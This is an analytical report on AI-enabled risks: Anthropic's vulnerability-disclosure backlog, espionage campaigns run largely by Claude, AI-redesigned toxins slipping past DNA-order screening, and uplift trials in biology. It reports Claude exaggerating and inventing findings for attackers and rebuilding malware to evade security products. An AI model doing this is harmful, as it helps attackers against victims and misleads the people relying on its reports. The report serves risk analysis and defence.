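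As Anthropic says, human checking limits how many flaws it can report, but maintainers patch flaws even more slowly than Anthropic reports them. Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and the number of patched flaws by about three. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At three patches a day, maintainers would need slightly more than four years to clear it, even with no new reports. If Anthropic hired more people to check findings, it would mainly add to the backlog.

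The true backlog is smaller than that. Some of the unchecked reports are false alarms, maintainers decide not to fix some real bugs, and Anthropic misses some patches released without public notice. In May, Anthropic pointed out that many reports were still within their 90-day window and that it expected many more patches soon. But the dashboard showed 421 patches in late August, so the pace had stayed at about three a day.

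Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they were already dealing with many poor AI-generated bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Companies that fix their own code move much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. That suggests the main shortage is of people with the time and authority to change the code, which a model that is better at finding flaws doesn't do much to fix.

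In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of findings. In September, the ledger listed only 202 fixed flaws, although the dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five reports, of which one was a real security flaw, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

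That is a small sample, and outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. But that percentage includes bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix and duplicates of known flaws, so it overstates how many reports are useful. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered some of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates of its own. The number of patches better indicates how much safer the software has become, though a patch may fix something minor.

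Schneier's blog criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the report on each withheld finding. When it releases a report, anyone can check that the text matches the hash and so hasn't been rewritten since the hash was published. Until then, outsiders can't judge whether the flaw is serious.

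### Attack against installation

On the dashboard, "patched" means the maintainers have published a fix. Anthropic warns that users may not have installed it, and the dashboard doesn't count installations, which matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the slow cases and makes repair look faster than it is.

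Attackers can be faster than that. Root, a company that sells patches for older versions of software, describes a flaw in the messaging software Apache ActiveMQ that went unnoticed for 13 years. Attackers were exploiting it nine days after its disclosure, with more than 7,500 servers exposed. This is a single case from a company with a commercial interest in the problem, so it is weak evidence of the typical time. But an organisation that took 30 days to install the fix would have been exposed to ongoing attacks for three weeks.

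Anthropic also generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it will replace its 90-day deadline for maintainers with 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, 45 days for others and seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. Maintainers who are making progress will get short extensions.

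The shorter deadlines make sense if attackers will soon find the same flaws. They are risky for projects that can't keep up, because details of a flaw could become public before it is fixed. Anthropic intends to agree on a manageable pace with each project before sending it large numbers of reports. That protects the maintainers but delays Anthropic's reports of other flaws.

Organisations can reduce the damage from late patches. Both AISI and Anthropic recommend ordinary precautions, such as strict access controls and thorough activity logs. These work against many flaws, including ones nobody has found yet.

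### HAWK and equipment that nobody can easily update

Flaws are easiest to fix before anyone depends on the system that contains them. HAWK is a method for producing digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or a software update is genuine. A team that included Leo Ducas designed it to resist future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The American standards agency NIST was considering HAWK as a standard, and in May 2026 it advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to a third round after 18 months of evaluation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

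On 28 July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that the company's researchers had found using Mythos Preview. The attack roughly halves the block size, which largely determines how hard it is to recover a secret key. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew their method the next day. No working system used HAWK, so nobody had to install a fix.

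If Mythos Preview had found the weakness after a decade of use, the withdrawal would have been only the first step. *Mythos-Class Frontier Models and PQC Migration* (2026) describes the current move to quantum-resistant methods as a many-year job that covers company networks, industrial machinery, military systems and the small computers built into other devices. Each has to switch while still being able to communicate with the rest.

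wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, shows what can happen after a successful repair. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine. The maintainers patched it. But the makers of affected devices still have to build the corrected library into their own software, and the owners have to install the result. If a manufacturer has gone out of business, or a factory can't stop a machine to update it, the flaw stays. For such equipment the owner may have to rely on keeping it off the internet or replacing it.

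AI that finds flaws early clearly helps new designs, but it can make old equipment less secure, because attackers may be able to use a newly public flaw for years.

### What attackers did with weaker models

Even without Mythos Preview, attackers have used AI to break into organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

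Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, looked for flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking around to breaking in, when to use stolen passwords and what data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

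Several outside experts doubted the 80–90% figure. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said the campaign looked more like advanced automation than true autonomy, and that existing tools could have achieved similar efficiency. In the same article, Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the account plausible but probably overstated, and Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but was worried by how far the AI had coordinated them. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the report "a marketing stunt". It also reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published none of the digital traces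 that would let others look for the same attackers.

The percentage of the work done by AI is a poor measure of danger in any case. A few minutes of human judgement may decide whether an attack works, and an AI that does only half the work still lets the same team attack more targets.

Anthropic did publish such traces for several of the cases in its next major account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The account appeared in September and covers December 2025 to August 2026. The operators chose the targets and reviewed what the AI stole, while AI agents did much of the work in between.

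| Who | What the AI did | What succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| A group with suspected links to Russian intelligence | Ran most stages of the campaign and rebuilt the group's malicious software whenever security products recognised it | Theft of mail from at least eight organisations and of more than 300,000 national identity records |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Did nearly all the work in one large theft | Theft of data belonging to about 200 customers of one software provider |
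| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for new flaws while the operators were away | More than a dozen possible zero days in one month, and break-ins at a retailer and an education company |
| One French-speaking political activist | Scouted targets, reviewed code and helped develop an attack | Theft of about 140,000 records, some of them showing people's political opinions |

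Anthropic chose these as its most notable cases, so they are not typical, but they suggest that skill is less of a barrier than it was. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) points out that investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was behind it. Anthropic no longer considers that sign reliable. In a study of 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out by how well they coordinated AI systems rather than by technical skill.

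Anthropic found no hacking with its Mythos-class models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but did not succeed. In that sense defenders kept their head start, although Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models.

Glasswing could not have stopped many of these attacks. Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with stolen passwords or access keys, which work even on fully patched software. The campaigns were mostly thefts, and none caused the lasting collapse that would count as a catastrophe. The most worrying claim came from criminals who had broken into an energy company and said they could remotely control the electric-car chargers in its customers' homes.

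### Why more investment might help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) anticipated part of this in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They concluded that when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, attackers benefit at first and defenders later. Better tools have much the same effect as more effort, so the argument also applies to AI.

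Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find *A* of them at random, the defender finds *D* of them at random, and neither number is larger than *N*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so on average:

usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

If an attacker and a defender each find 10 of a program's 100 flaws, the defender will probably miss about nine of the attacker's ten, and those nine remain usable. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25 usable flaws, the worst case for the defender. If each finds 90, the number falls back to about nine, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to guarding a border. A wall along half the border does little good because attackers can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful.

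The simple model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. It also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but under Glasswing, maintainers had patched only about one in eight reported flaws by November. If each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws and the defender repairs flaws at that rate, it makes about 11 repairs, leaving the attacker with about 80 usable flaws instead of nine. If AI improves discovery for both sides while the number of repairs stays the same, the attacker's total keeps rising and the defender never reaches the later, safer stage.

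*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) offers a newer model that treats discovery and repair separately. The defender chooses how much to invest in each, and the attacker then responds. The attacker gives up when the rate of discovery multiplied by the rate of repair is high enough, so a defender who repairs very slowly would need an enormous rate of discovery. Even that may not be enough for a volunteer project, where extra discoveries just wait to be repaired.

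Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also suggests that defenders benefit when automated tools tend to find the same flaws, because the defender is then more likely to have found whatever the attacker finds. There is some evidence of this overlap. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them, and noted that several researchers sometimes report the same AI-discovered flaw. But overlap helps only if the defender acts on the discovery. While thousands of flaws are waiting for repair, attackers with similar tools are likely to find the same ones.

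The assumption that nobody adds new flaws is doubtful too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that AI may also lead to more software, and more complex software, to defend. The paper applies the argument to "trailing-edge" organisations, which are slow to adopt new defences. They may stay in the stage that favours attackers long after a company like Mozilla has left it. Firefox has a paid team and updates itself on most people's computers, so it could plausibly reach the point where attackers have little left to find. Many volunteer projects are far from that point, and some old devices will never reach it.

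## AI-designed proteins and the screening of DNA orders

Programs that check orders for synthetic DNA struggled to recognise dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. This flaw was easier to repair than most of those found under Project Glasswing, because only a few programs had it.

### Why DNA makers are a checkpoint

Biologists often order DNA rather than make it themselves. They send a company a sequence written in the letters A, C, G and T, and within days the company posts back the physical material. This matters for security because a virus is little more than genetic code in a protein shell, and the code of many dangerous viruses is public. In 2002 scientists built a working virus from its published code, at a cost of $300,000. Equivalent material now costs less than $1,000, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). (IFP, the Institute for Progress, is an American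 think tank. The guide's authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA screening, so they have a stake in the subject.)

Researchers compared more than 200 points where someone could obstruct a biological attack and judged synthetic DNA the most promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it. A DNA order also shows what the customer wants to make, unlike an order for pipettes. Only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and roughly 70% of them are in China, the United States and the European Union.

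A company that screens DNA orders uses software to compare each order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The software flags close matches for further review. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, since different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. The company also checks who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

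*Beyond sequence similarity* points out that in practice the software can only rule out known sequences of concern and their close variants, so it cannot confirm that an order is safe.

### How protein-design AI weakens the check

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its function depends largely on that shape. Two quite different chains can fold into similar shapes. This was a minor problem for screening when it was hard to change a natural protein heavily without breaking it. AI protein design models make such changes easier, because they can propose thousands of new chains that are predicted to fold in the same way. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning. Screening that looks for similar sequences can miss these new chains, just as a plagiarism checker that looks for copied phrases can miss a thoroughly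 reworded essay.

Companies could set the software to flag weaker resemblances, but it would then flag more harmless orders too. Malicious orders are certainly rare. If, to use invented figures, one order in a million were malicious and the software wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, staff would have to review about 10,000 harmless orders for each malicious one. So a useful fix has to catch more of the dangerous variants without flagging many more harmless orders.

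### What the Microsoft-led study found

In autumn 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann first tested whether DNA-order screening would catch AI-redesigned toxins. They used AI to redesign a single toxin in thousands of ways and, working with two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, found that virtually all the variants passed screening. Jake Beal, whose team makes one of the screening programs, ran 10,000 altered versions of a toxin through it, and it caught almost none, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

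The full study, *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues took 72 natural proteins of concern, mostly toxins with a few viral proteins, and used three open-source design models to generate 76,080 variants. They sent these to the developers of four screening programs. Many of the variants would probably not work as proteins, so the team used an AI tool that predicts folding to identify those more likely to work. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes these methods.

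| | Result |
|---|---|
| Natural proteins, before the update | The programs flagged nearly all |
| AI-designed variants in the 2023 pilot | Virtually all passed |
| AI-designed variants in the full study, before the update | Many passed, including hundreds of potentially dangerous ones |
| Potentially dangerous variants, after the update | About 3% passed |

A 3% miss rate doesn't give an attacker a 3% chance of success, because the protein would also have to work, and someone would have to produce it and use it to hurt people. The team did the whole study on computers, as Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* notes, so nobody knows how many of the variants would be toxic. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that laboratory tests would be an important reality check but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid them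 (Michigan Public, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, 2025).

*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* avoided this problem by using the same kind of AI tools to redesign harmless proteins, which were then tested in the laboratory. The results suggest that the tools may not yet be able to change a protein enough for the updated software to miss it while keeping the protein working. This is reassuring about the tools tested, but it is much weaker evidence about future ones. The IFP guide, which also cites this experiment, predicts that AI progress will quickly erode the margin of safety.

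### A repair made in secret

At the 2023 workshop, Horvitz showed a paper on the first results to Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, who advised against distributing it. The researchers treated the problem like a zero-day vulnerability in software. Before telling the public, they informed biosecurity experts in federal agencies and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members screen their orders, and then worked on a fix with the developers of the screening programs. Beal suggested telling anyone who had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since they were already close enough to the problem.

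According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the confidential work with partners took ten months and the whole project took about two years. Part of the remaining time was spent working out how to publish. The first version was kept vague partly to prevent others from reproducing the work, and *Science* rejected it because it was too vague to reproduce. The journal eventually published the paper, and a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, took charge of the sensitive data, which researchers must apply to access. Horvitz said no scientific publication had used such an arrangement before.

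Ten months is much longer than the usual 90-day deadline in software. The design models were open source, so anyone could already download them when Horvitz and Wittmann noticed the problem. The adaptation buffer had therefore run out before the repair began, and the defence arrived at least ten months late. No one is known to have used the flaw in that time. Secrecy probably helped, as did the small number of people trying to make biological weapons and the difficulty of the other steps required. A software company that left a serious flaw open for ten months could not count on it going unexploited.

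The repair had one large advantage over Glasswing, because a handful of developers could improve screening at every company that used their software. But better software doesn't help at companies that don't screen DNA orders.

### Who still doesn't screen

A common estimate gives IGSC members about 80% of the world market, but the share of companies that screen can be much lower than the share of sales, and an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen adequately. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Its methods were controversial, but the IFP guide says that several unpublished studies support the general conclusion. The guide bases this on involvement in one of those studies and access to the evidence from two others, which outsiders can't check.

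Companies have little commercial reason to screen. If their DNA contributed to a disaster, investigators might never trace it back to them, and checking customers costs money that competitors can save by not doing it. AI is lowering that cost. In one study the guide cites, AI-assisted customer checks cost $1.18 each, compared with $14.04 for human review, and were at least as accurate.

The authors aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030. They base this partly on a model of an attacker who may try several suppliers. A simpler version shows the main idea. Let *c* be the share of suppliers that screen, *e* the chance that screening catches a dangerous order, and *r* the chance that getting caught ends the whole attempt, because the police step in or the attacker gives up. If the attacker chooses suppliers at random and otherwise keeps trying:

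chance of eventually getting the DNA = (1 − *c* × *e*) ÷ (1 − *c* × *e* × (1 − *r*))

With invented values of 90% for *e* and 50% for *r*, the attacker succeeds about 90% of the time if 20% of suppliers screen orders, 71% if 50% do, and 44% if 80% do. Early gains in coverage help little because the attacker has so many other suppliers to try. Reporting suspicious orders matters as much as refusing them, because if getting caught has no consequences (*r* = 0), a persistent attacker always succeeds eventually unless screening is perfect.

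The formula also assumes that attackers can't tell which suppliers screen. The guide calls this uncertainty essential and opposes publishing lists of companies that screen. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter used to track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. But the comparison overstates what partial screening can do. A transmitter could lead the police to a whole criminal operation, whereas patchy screening achieves almost nothing in the guide's own model.

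### Benchtop machines and split orders

Benchtop synthesisers print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so customers can bypass the companies. There aren't many of these machines yet, and the DNA they can make is still fairly short, but both are changing. Screening can be built into the machines, and the IFP guide argues that doing so now would be far easier than refitting thousands of them later. By the guide's count, nobody in the world was working on this full-time in June 2026.

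Split orders, in which a customer buys a sequence in pieces and joins them afterwards, are harder to screen because a short piece contains less information. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a follow-up to the *Science* study, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut 5,505 sequences, mainly AI-designed variants, into about 700,000 fragments and tested the four updated programs on them. Without further changes, two of the programs reliably detected variants from pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA). Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one flagged too many harmless ones, but alternative versions of both did better.

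This is good evidence that the repair also works on fragments. But the team submitted all the fragments of each sequence as a single order, so the study doesn't show what happens if a customer splits them between companies and none sees the whole sequence. Companies would have to share information about their orders to catch this, and work on a clearing house has begun. Many would need to join, since up to five times as many companies make short strands as make gene-length DNA.

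### The rules in late 2026

Screening began as a voluntary practice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to private efforts that followed the 2002 virus experiment. In April 2024 the US government made it a condition of federal funding for life sciences research, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules, and on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, the White House issued a new policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the changes. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that also works on biological threats.)

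| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same |
| Shortest DNA to screen | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 by October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Evidence that screening works | Suppliers vouch for themselves | NIST tests the screening programs and the suppliers |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that an approved screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |

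The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers who break it can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. NIST has already been running monthly tests of screening since August 2025.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a small group of attackers would probably fall into one of these categories. A supplier that serves only private customers can carry on as before. The policy is also in some tension with the IFP guide's advice, because buyers have to know which suppliers the government has approved, and a list of those suppliers narrows down which others might not screen.

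Several specialists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, welcomed the policy but pointed to further gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT was concerned about orders split between suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to take back old ones. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

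Only Congress can extend the duty to screen DNA orders to everyone. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders and undergo audits and test attacks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of DNA companies signed an open letter calling for legislation. In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to merge the competing Senate and House bills and pass the result in its next term.

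Europe had no working mandate either when the IFP guide appeared in June. The EU had included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, which otherwise mostly loosens regulation, and the British government had called mandatory screening a priority. In the meantime, American rules may have some effect abroad. At least one German supplier adopted a better screening program because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market could spread screening more widely without a treaty.

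### Is screening worth the trouble?

An attacker may not need synthetic DNA. Gronvall notes that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch, and someone who already has a live pathogen can modify it. Screening may also guard against very few people. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who chairs the IGSC's board, told NPR that his company had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. He thought the number of people attempting misuse might be close to zero.

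Twist's record is evidence that such orders are rare, but it covers only orders that aroused suspicion, which the AI-designed variants in the 2023 pilot would not have done. The record also comes from a time when few people had the skill to use dangerous DNA, and AI may give more people that skill.

Supporters reply that screening is useful even if it doesn't stop every attacker, because it forces some onto a slower or harder route and gives the police a chance to notice others. The customer check still works when the software misses a dangerous sequence. Live pathogen collections and laboratories that do experiments for paying clients can add their own checks. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* reports that Google DeepMind has shown developers can put a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. The mark helps only if the designer uses a tool that adds it.

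The reply is convincing as long as the layers don't all fail for the same reason. A company that doesn't screen orders probably won't check its customers either, so both layers would be missing. Better protein design could also weaken screening software everywhere at once. Wittmann and colleagues expect similarity checks to become less effective as design tools improve, and want programs that predict what a protein does instead of comparing it with known ones. By July 2026, researchers had started building such programs, but none was ready for use.

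Screening also does nothing once an outbreak has started. Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whichever route an attacker took and in a natural pandemic.

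## Biological weapons and novices: uplift trials and expert forecasts

Someone who obtains dangerous DNA still has to turn it into a working virus, and lack of laboratory skill has long been one of the main barriers. Researchers run uplift trials to test whether AI lowers that barrier. They give one group AI models and the internet, and a control group the internet alone. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and the researchers compare how many people succeed in each. The control group shows how many would have succeeded without AI.

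Most of this research concerns novices. They far outnumber trained virologists, so even a small rise in the share of novices who could make a virus would add many potential attackers.

### Written tests and laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test, published by Götting and colleagues in 2025, consists of questions about solving practical problems in a virology laboratory. It excludes explicitly hazardous material, and most of its questions include an image (172 of the 279 in the version described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)). Each question lists several statements, and the person or model must select all the true ones and no others. Five statements allow 32 possible answers, so guessing rarely works.

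Expert virologists averaged about 22%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of them on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported a score of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

A high score shows that a model can answer questions written by experts. A novice in a laboratory has to notice when something has gone wrong, describe it to the model, recognise a wrong answer, and do the work by hand. Part of this depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, which people pick up through practice rather than reading.

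### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest test of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience with the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

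The participants worked independently for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions on how to do the tasks. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The tasks resembled the main steps of building a virus from its genetic code, though the trial used a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

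| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the control group completed all three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

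The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Because so few participants succeeded, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing the results, the team therefore devised a further analysis that combined the data from all five tasks. It estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Together, these results suggest that AI gave a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely.

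The control group's results are worrying because over half the group succeeded at growing cells, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, argue that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The result for growing cells supports their argument, but the low success rates in the later tasks suggest that inexperience still stops most people.

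A real attacker's chances could be better or worse than the participants'. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. But it also gave people only eight weeks and forbade them to study at home.

### Novices at a computer

In the same month that Active Site published its results, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect from similar models. The study gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight sets of biology tasks. It was a joint project of SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers.

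Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each usually did a single coding task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). It compares the odds of a correct answer, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy.

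On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while the experts scored 22%. The experts may have had less time per question, so this doesn't show that the novices had become better virologists. AI made no clear difference to results on one long design problem, possibly because Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper that explained the method. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't using them as effectively as they could have.

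About 90% of the participants who used AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. But many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory problems, which a well-designed safeguard should usually allow, so this evidence is too weak to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that safeguards barely reduce dangerous use.

### Why the results differ

Both studies used models of the same generation, so differences between models can't explain much of the gap. One likely explanation is that text teaches manual skills poorly. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The people who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

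Bad advice was also part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA assembly task. Its first step, picking the right pieces of DNA from a list and deciding how to join them, needed no manual skill.

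Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group who requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) assembled the DNA correctly, so manual work seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and some then used them. The notebooks showed that only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate at the manual stage was 41%.

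Better advice could therefore have made a large difference on this task. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the manual work.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. The researchers therefore expect that future trials could find more uplift. Only another laboratory trial can show whether novices would benefit more.

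Results on written tasks have already changed in a similar way, although the studies differ too much for an exact comparison. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight, statistically insignificant advantage in planning biological threats. RAND found no significant difference in a similar exercise. By 2025, uplift in written tasks was much easier to find. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53.

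Apart from the Active Site trial, there was little laboratory evidence from the same period. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with staff who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Pilots of this kind had ten participants or fewer, too few to support firm conclusions.

### How old the evidence is

Claude Opus 4 was one of the newest models available when the Active Site trial began, but it was nine months old by the time the results came out.

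| Date | Event | Months after the release of Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 | 0 |
| 26 June 2025 | The Active Site trial begins | 1 |
| 22 August 2025 | The trial ends | 3 |
| 18 February 2026 | Hong and colleagues publish the results | 9 |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | 10½ |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic reports its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 | 15 |
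| 6 November 2026 | Rodriguez and colleagues explain some of the failures | 17½ |

METR counted four frontier model launches during the trial, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks.

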